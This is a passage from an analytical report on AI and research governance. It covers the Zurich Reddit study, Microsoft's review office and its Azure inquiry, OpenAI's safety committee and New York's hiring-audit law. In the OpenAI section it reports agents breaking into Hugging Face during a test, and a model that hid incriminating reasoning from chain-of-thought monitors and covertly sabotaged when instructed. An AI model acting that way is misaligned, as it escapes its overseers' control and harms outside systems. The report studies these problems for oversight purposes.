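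The researchers faced consequences only after the moderators complained to the university. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and said it would investigate. The researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit made legal demands, and a data protection official told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible legal violations, particularly the apparent profiling of some users. In Bovens's terms, the researchers had to answer for their actions to their university and the public, but not to the committee that had advised them beforehand.

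Stanford's review can hold up a grant, but it would not have been the right safeguard here, because the main wrong was to the people in the experiment and Stanford tells researchers to leave such risks to the IRB. An American IRB with authority over the study could have refused to approve it without better arrangements for consent. But the federal rules cover only research with federal funding and studies that support an application to the Food and Drug Administration, so a privately funded team could fall outside them. Posting comments also costs little, so withholding a grant might not have stopped the study. And researchers willing to disregard a committee's advice might also have promised a funder to follow it and then broken the promise.

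The Zurich committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. Coordination could matter a good deal, because moderators know their users and can object while researchers can still redesign the study. Neither change would by itself oblige researchers to follow the committee's advice.

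## Microsoft's responsible AI staff and its use of outside lawyers

Microsoft pays staff to review its AI products as part of their regular work. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), they handled more than 450 sensitive cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or nearly two every working day. By comparison, Stanford's reviewers are professors with other duties, which limits how many proposals they can read, and Axon's ethics board held two full meetings a year.

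Microsoft's responsible AI staff can ask an engineer a question the same day it comes up, and they are still there after a release if something goes wrong. But they depend on what colleagues and customers tell them. In August 2025, journalists reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft hired an outside law firm to find out whether this was true.

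### From a committee to an office

Microsoft set up the Aether Committee in 2016 to advise its senior leaders on AI. The name stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. One of the committee's working groups dealt with sensitive uses, and its advice led Microsoft to turn down some customers' requests and limit others.

Reuters reported in 2019 that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition software to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft declined because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so police would have stopped innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often. Axon's board objected to face matching on similar grounds that year, but Microsoft turned down a customer that was ready to buy.

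In 2019 Microsoft moved much of this work into an Office of Responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. The office took over reviewing sensitive uses and worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for product teams. Aether continued to advise.

The new office could rely on duties as well as persuasion. Under the version of the Standard that Microsoft issued in 2022, a team had to report any sensitive use to the office, meet whatever requirements the review produced, and check its systems again at least once a year. A use is sensitive if the AI could do one of the following:

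- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities in an important way, for example by deciding who gets health care first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains how a review works, using a request for face recognition as an example. An employee enters the proposal in a central system. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who promotes the rules within a division, gathers the facts with the office and the product team. The champ then assesses the likely effects on individuals and society and looks for past cases that settle the matter. If there are none, or the proposal needs more expertise, it goes to Aether's working group.

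Microsoft's reviewers have a big advantage over a part-time board because they can draw on past cases. The company has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so reviewers can treat similar requests alike and spend their time on new kinds. These decisions are mostly private, unlike the Oversight Board's rulings, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft follows its own precedents when a large contract is at stake.

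Senior executives oversee the programme. A Responsible AI Council of vice-presidents from every part of the business meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The programme's leaders also regularly brief a committee of the company's directors. Microsoft promises in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk in an advanced model that it can't sufficiently reduce. This would give it the power to stop a product, but Microsoft itself would judge whether the risk was too high.

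### Copilot Health, from review to release

Microsoft's consumer products receive more than 50 million health questions a day. In response, the company developed Copilot Health, where people can combine their questions with their medical records and data from devices such as smartwatches. In a sensitive-use review, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks, that the program might rely on poor sources and that it might answer before it had enough information about the person asking.

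The second risk is easy to miss because a factually correct answer can still be dangerous. Microsoft gives the example of a user who complains of calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long flight. A doctor would want to know about the flight, since the pain could come from a blood clot. The team therefore designed the program to ask follow-up questions based on clinical practice. To deal with the first risk, the team adopted the National Academy of Medicine's criteria for credible sources and added answers written by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

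Clinical and safety experts helped design automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the program's answers, and other testers tried to make it fail. In May 2026 Microsoft released the program to selected adults in the United States, the group its user research had covered.

This work took medical knowledge, months of contact with the engineers and the authority to recruit hundreds of testers, so no board that meets a few times a year could have done it. Microsoft's case study shows that the staff followed a careful process, but not how safe the finished product was. It gives no error rate, and it doesn't record what the reviewers asked the team to change or whether anyone wanted to delay the release.

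In another case in the same report, reviewers did accept a tradeoff. Testers of an image generator found that it might add children to a scene when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, knowing it would also block some harmless pictures.

Microsoft's totals are harder to interpret. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, about ten every working day. To handle so many, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. An employee who misunderstands a question could cause the software to select too few requirements for a risky product, though Microsoft says it has added quality controls. These figures are the company's own, and its account of the reviews doesn't include how many products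 they stopped or delayed, so the totals don't show how strict the reviews were.

### The 2023 layoffs and what ethics staff told researchers

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. The team had helped product designers apply the rules that the company's Office of Responsible AI wrote. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020 and about seven after a later reorganisation.

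The team had warned that an image generator could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without blocking those names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

Some former members felt betrayed, according to WinBuzzer (2023), while Microsoft replied that Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering group were still at work. In a blog post that May, Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Ethics work at Microsoft therefore continued after the layoffs, but the company lost people whose job was to work directly with designers, and a company can cut that kind of job without changing its published principles.

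Interviews from the same period suggest that ethics staff elsewhere were also in a weak position. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied the "ethics owners" whom technology companies had put in charge of ethics. They found that these employees had to work within their industry's beliefs that talented insiders can solve most problems, that the solution is usually technical, and that the market decides what is possible. They could propose a checklist much more easily than they could question a profitable product.

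Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Product teams had launch dates to meet and didn't want delays. Companies rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Ethics staff usually had to persuade people they couldn't instruct, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to do this. Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

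*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on interviews with 26 professionals, found the same lack of authority. Staff got around it by telling product teams that regulation was coming or by presenting ethical problems as product defects. Both arguments worked, but they left little room for objections unrelated to compliance or quality.

These samples are small, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. The first two studies also predate most current AI law. But all three found that ethics staff had trouble getting their way when they could only persuade. A compulsory review such as Microsoft's should help, because a product team can't skip it. It doesn't protect the reviewer's job, though, and the 2023 layoffs included staff who did other ethics work.

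### What staff have to know

Reviewers can do little with their authority if they don't understand what they are reviewing. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for organisations to train staff and partners in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties. It also calls for organisations to define, assess and document the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems, which requires more than counting who attended a course.

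The competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to work out what its people need to know if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure that they have the necessary education, training or experience. The organisation must also act to fill any gaps, check whether the action worked, and keep evidence of competence. It decides for itself what competence a job requires, so an organisation with low expectations can still comply. Microsoft holds certificates under the standard for Copilot Health and several other products. The certificates concern how the company manages AI and don't establish that Copilot Health gives safe answers.

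Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). Since an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That overstates the change a little, because the old wording already asked only for best efforts. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

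None of these rules requires a company to employ an ethicist or a lawyer, and they cover an organisation's own staff, not the qualifications of outside auditors. Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees completed its latest conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, and that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threats to AI agents. The workshops probably matter more, since they taught a skill to people who need it, though neither figure measures what participants learned.

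### The phone recordings on Azure

Trained staff and a compulsory review didn't prevent the most serious dispute over Microsoft's technology in recent years. It concerned Azure, the company's cloud platform, where customers rent storage, computing power and AI services. Employees had protested for months against the Israeli military's use of Azure during the war in Gaza. Microsoft fired two of them after they protested at its 50th-anniversary event in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*

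On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review, in which its own staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The reviewers found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. According to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, Microsoft did not name the firm or release its report. Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

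Less than three months later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

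Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services.

Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't look at their content in this type of investigation.

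Microsoft has a good reason to promise not to open customers' files, since a hospital or a newspaper would hesitate to store files with a company that opened them whenever someone made an accusation. But the promise left the central question unanswered, because business records can show how much storage a customer bought but not whose voices are on the recordings.

The records gave Microsoft enough evidence to disable specific storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services. By then the recordings may already have left the Netherlands. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved them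 within days of the story, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

Like the first inquiry, the second relied on Microsoft's own records, but it reached a different result. The most likely explanation is that the journalists had told the investigators where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments. Without leaks, ethics staff and lawyers might not have found the recordings.

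The sensitive-use programme was already running when Unit 8200 and Microsoft began working together in 2021, but Microsoft's final account of the inquiry doesn't mention it. One possible reason is that the programme reviews uses of AI, and renting out storage for audio files may not have seemed like one. Another is that headquarters didn't know enough. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Several managers from its governance division also left, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

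Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change, and clearer guidance for employees. It had also opened a channel for staff to report concerns about technology anonymously.

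Microsoft's fifth promise, to look again at how it manages security clearances outside the United States, may matter most. An employee with a clearance might know what a military customer is doing and be legally forbidden to tell headquarters. Ethics training would not solve that problem. Microsoft could refuse any contract that doesn't let at least one person outside the local office know what the work is for.

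### What lawyers add, and for whom

Microsoft's lawyers could treat a moral complaint as a question of whether a customer had broken the terms of service. Those terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft could disable services without first settling every argument about the war. Lawyers are also trained to preserve documents, question witnesses and distinguish what witnesses saw from what they heard from others. Few ethics boards have those skills, and Axon's board couldn't have searched the company's email.

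In-house lawyers also have a reporting duty that ethicists lack. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report it to someone more senior, and if necessary to the directors. But lawyers owe this duty to the company, so a lawyer who thinks a lawful contract will hurt people on another continent can advise against it and then has to accept the company's decision.

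Microsoft hired the law firm Covington for its experience with independent investigations and human rights, and decided what to make public. The firm could suggest improvements, but only Microsoft could withdraw a service.

Microsoft calls its internal reviews "attorney-directed". This matters because legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose is legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. This may make employees more candid, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can later give their statements to a prosecutor.

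Privilege also discourages publication. A company that releases its lawyers' report may lose privilege over the report and related material, so its lawyers have reason to recommend a short summary instead. On 7 May 2026, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. The summary that followed cites two pieces of evidence, the storage in the Netherlands and the AI services, but gives no quantities or dates for either. As The Decoder pointed out, it also omits the departures at Microsoft Israel.

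Privilege can't justify all of this secrecy, because it protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Microsoft could have kept its lawyers' advice private and still published how much storage the unit used, when employees first learned what it was for, and who approved the work. Some of those details might be confidential to protect the customer, but Microsoft could have said which ones.

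A legal inquiry can also be too narrow. Covington could help establish whether a customer had broken Microsoft's terms, but not whether Microsoft should have built a separate area of its cloud for a military intelligence agency. The surveillance may have continued after the breach ended, if the recordings were moved to another company's servers. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI.

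Microsoft says it usually has outside specialists carry out formal human rights assessments, and that its wider programme consults vulnerable people or their representatives. The methods it describes for the Azure inquiry include no interviews with Palestinians. They couldn't have told Microsoft what was on the servers, but they might have described how the surveillance had affected them, which Microsoft's invoices could not show.

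On 7 December 2026, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* reported a complaint by two advocacy groups. The groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. If the Dutch data protection authority takes up the case, European privacy law lets it demand access to personal data that Covington never saw.

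## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can overrule the company's executives, whereas Microsoft's ethics staff and outside lawyers could stop a product only if executives agreed. The committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk rules. It is not publicly known to have blocked a release, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that such a decision would hold. In 2023 the directors used their greater power to dismiss the chief executive, but he was back within five days.

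### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit company to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that company. The directors owed their duties to the mission rather than to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

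On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the staff no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it though he had voted for the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were off the board. Fortune (2024) described the three as focused on AGI safety.

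The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, although his conduct had not required his removal.

The directors' decision to fire Altman didn't last because the company depended on people who were free to leave. If the directors had held out, even with a court's backing, much of the staff might have gone to build the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Employees also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors made things worse by offering only a vague explanation, which gave employees little reason to side with them. A specific account of what Altman had done might have divided the staff.

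A narrower power, such as delaying a release, would have been more likely to work. Dismissing Altman put everyone's job and shares at risk at once, and the directors couldn't do it partially. Delaying one model by a month costs money, but few people would resign over it, and the executives stay in place to fix the problem.

### From advice to authority

The committee started out with much less power than it has now. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on safety and security, with the first set due in 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of the directors leading it, so he helped review his own company's safety. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* listed three other directors and six employees, counting Altman among the employees, which means five of the nine members worked for him.

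Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make machine learning models safe and hard to manipulate, joined in August (OpenAI, 2024).

That September OpenAI turned the group into an independent committee of the board with Kolter as chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left and that the committee, which could previously only make recommendations, gained the power to delay launches. Company leaders would brief members on the safety evaluations for major models. The committee could then, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. That wording left unclear whether the four members could stop a release if the other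 directors disagreed.

### What the 2025 restructuring added

OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Fortune reported that former employees protested that the plan would also weaken oversight by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After both officials intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

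In October 2025 the two states agreed not to object, on conditions. Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Several concern the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, not the business.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.
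- A contract between the nonprofit and the business gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair can't be a director of the business but may attend all of that board's meetings, and receives the information that the board regularly gets.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and not stockholders' profits.

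The second condition is especially valuable because it lets the committee act on a danger that nobody had thought to write a test for. Without it, executives could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests.

The approval right is harder to interpret. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appoints, gives advice but can't hold up the decision. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions. A release can therefore go ahead unless the directors object. A true approval right would be considerably stronger, because the release would have to wait until they agreed, and busy directors who did nothing would delay it. California's memorandum calls the right "consistent with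 current practice", so it may have changed little. The contract, which OpenAI had to give to California's attorney general, presumably specifies how the right works.

The committee also has a role when the rules change. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European AI law, staff must present material updates to the committee "for oversight", but the document doesn't require the committee's consent.

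### What the two states can enforce

California can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must notify the state before it materially changes the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain larger changes, such as a change of control over the business. The state can hire experts to examine those larger changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

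The states would have a clear case if OpenAI tried to abolish the committee's power or kept its chair out of board meetings. They have much less control over how the committee uses that power. Neither set of conditions gives an official a say in whether a particular model is safe enough. The right to notice gives the states time to sue, but not a veto. An attorney general could argue that directors had breached their duties by ignoring a danger, but would first have to find out about it.

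Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

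### The delays of 2026

In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the states' word, "require", though he may have been speaking loosely. Saying whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release would have answered Weissman's charge, but Kolter declined because its proceedings are confidential.

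The committee had good reason to act in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that OpenAI's governance then faced its most significant test yet. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

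OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, having judged the new safeguards sufficient.

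At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont described the release as delayed, while Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped it.

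OpenAI therefore does hold back models, at least for a while. But its posts of 7 August and 1 September don't mention the committee, and Jain, who explained the September decision, is an employee. Management may have made the decisions alone.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a decision the committee might have questioned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check. When testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage without being detected, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model, and the company added monitoring to the released product, so sensible directors could still have approved the release.

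Still, OpenAI's thresholds didn't settle the matter. In the April 2025 framework, the categories that can hold up a release are biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The framework lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards only as a subject for more research. Astra's reduced monitorability was therefore the kind of problem the committee has the power to act on even when no threshold applies. The members may have insisted on the extra monitoring or just heard about the problem in a single briefing. The safety overview doesn't mention them either.

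### How to read a record with no refusals

If the committee never refuses a release, outsiders can't tell whether it is working well. If executives know that it will reject a model with weak safeguards, they will strengthen the safeguards before asking for approval. The members may also influence a release informally. Kolter might ask for more tests, and management might then delay the launch and announce the delay as its own decision. Or the members might accept management's reassurances and approve every model they are shown.

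Weissman's conclusion was premature, because a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the nonprofit's control is illusory. But OpenAI can't expect credit for good oversight that nobody outside the company can observe. The delays of 2026 don't settle whether the nonprofit's control is real, because the company was also under heavy outside pressure. For example, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

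Some confidentiality is reasonable. Executives may be less candid if their remarks could become public, and an account of why the committee stopped a model might show hackers the model's weaknesses. But OpenAI could publish each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how often it asked for more evidence and how often it imposed a condition. Stanford's founders published similar counts for their review, which at least showed that the panel did more than approve forms. California's memorandum already requires OpenAI's business to report publicly every year on progress towards its mission, so that report could include the figures. Other companies could do the same for the board committees they have promised for January 2027.

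Dated records would be even better evidence of the committee's influence. If the committee asked for stronger monitoring on a Monday and management postponed the launch that Thursday, the request probably contributed to the delay. California's attorney general could ask about such records at the quarterly meetings without making them public.

### What directors owe and what they can see

Directors have legal duties that members of an ethics board usually lack. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own. OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe their loyalty to the mission. Axon's ethics advisers could ignore a product without breaking any law, but a director who did so might be sued.

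In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. OpenAI's central risks surely include dangerous models.

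These duties give directors more reason to ask questions than to refuse a release. Delaware courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith, and directors may generally rely on reports from the company's officers. If the committee studied the evidence and approved a model that later caused great harm, its members would probably have met their duties. And since a nonprofit has no shareholders, it would usually be up to an attorney general to sue.

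The committee has good access to information, at least on paper. A Delaware director can inspect company records for purposes related to the role, and Kolter can attend the business's board meetings. The memorandum also entitles the nonprofit to reasonable use of the business's models and employees without charge. If the business disputes what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this right to have engineers run tests that management had not planned.

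But directors have to know what to ask for, and most of what they hear comes from management. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. Most of its supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The board depended on these two senior employees for much of its case, and both soon signed the letter against it.

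Part-time service makes the problem worse. Kolter runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a company. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be at the Critical level. That is little time for four people with other jobs to question evidence from the company's own specialists. When the restructuring took effect, every member except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, at least one more nonprofit director would serve only the nonprofit, but that person need not be on the committee.

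Employees can correct for some of this by taking concerns directly to the board, if they feel safe doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company admonished him for sending directors a memo about poor security. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, points out that his account is one-sided, though OpenAI hadn't answered it more than a week later.

In October 2026, three safety employees wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within company norms when they worked with outside safety groups. Balesni had discussed with board members an effort to keep the reasoning of advanced models readable across the industry. The three also mention rumours that one of them had shared a board-level memo, an allegation they say OpenAI never put to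 them. This too is only one side's account. But if the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, as the three fear, the committee may lose people who could tell it what a briefing left out.

It is also unclear what has happened to the staff who prepare such briefings. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

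The committee would be less dependent on management if it had a few technical staff whom only it could dismiss. Outside assessors could also help. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, including Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, as announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these assessors can report directly to the committee, its members will have evidence that the executives did not select.

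The committee might also find more support among staff than the board did in 2023. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Staff who worry about the speed of development would have less reason to revolt against a delay, especially if the committee explained it to them.

Anthropic, a rival developer, has a different safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Anthropic described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose and remove some of its directors, eventually a majority, and elect future trustees. Because the chief executive answers to the directors, the trustees have potential influence over everything Anthropic does. But they have no direct power over a release. If they objected to one, they would have to persuade or replace directors, and the model might go on sale first. A large enough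 majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors have no such vote over the committee, but they had no vote over the nonprofit's board in 2023 either.

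## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an outside audit of some of the software they use to choose among job applicants. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. By contrast, OpenAI chose to set up its safety committee, Google, Axon and Meta chose to set up their boards, and the audits that leading AI companies have promised the White House are voluntary.

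### What employers have to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning, statistics or other AI techniques to give candidates a score, ranking, label or recommendation. It covers this software only if the employer relies heavily on the output. Under the city's rules, reprinted in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), this means the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

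The law can apply to software that decides whom to interview, even if people make the final choice. It does not apply to software that searches for promising people who haven't applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another form of assessment,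 but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, entitles the candidate to one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't make clear whether fines multiply with the number of tools, applicants or job postings.

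The employer or the software's vendor picks the auditor. The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They disqualify anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

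That definition excludes the vendor's engineers and the employer's own staff. It allows an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year, and it sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70, meaning women were 70% as likely as men to get an interview. The men's ratio is 1.00 because they have the highest selection rate.

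For tools that give everyone a score instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Auditors have to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

US employment law has a rule of thumb for these ratios, called the four-fifths rule. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, regulators may suspect disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. *Null Compliance* explained in 2024 that a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 would typically have to justify its method, for example by showing that the tool measures a skill the job requires.

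Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to the department's guide, employers don't have to act on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish the 0.70, keep using the software and comply with this law.

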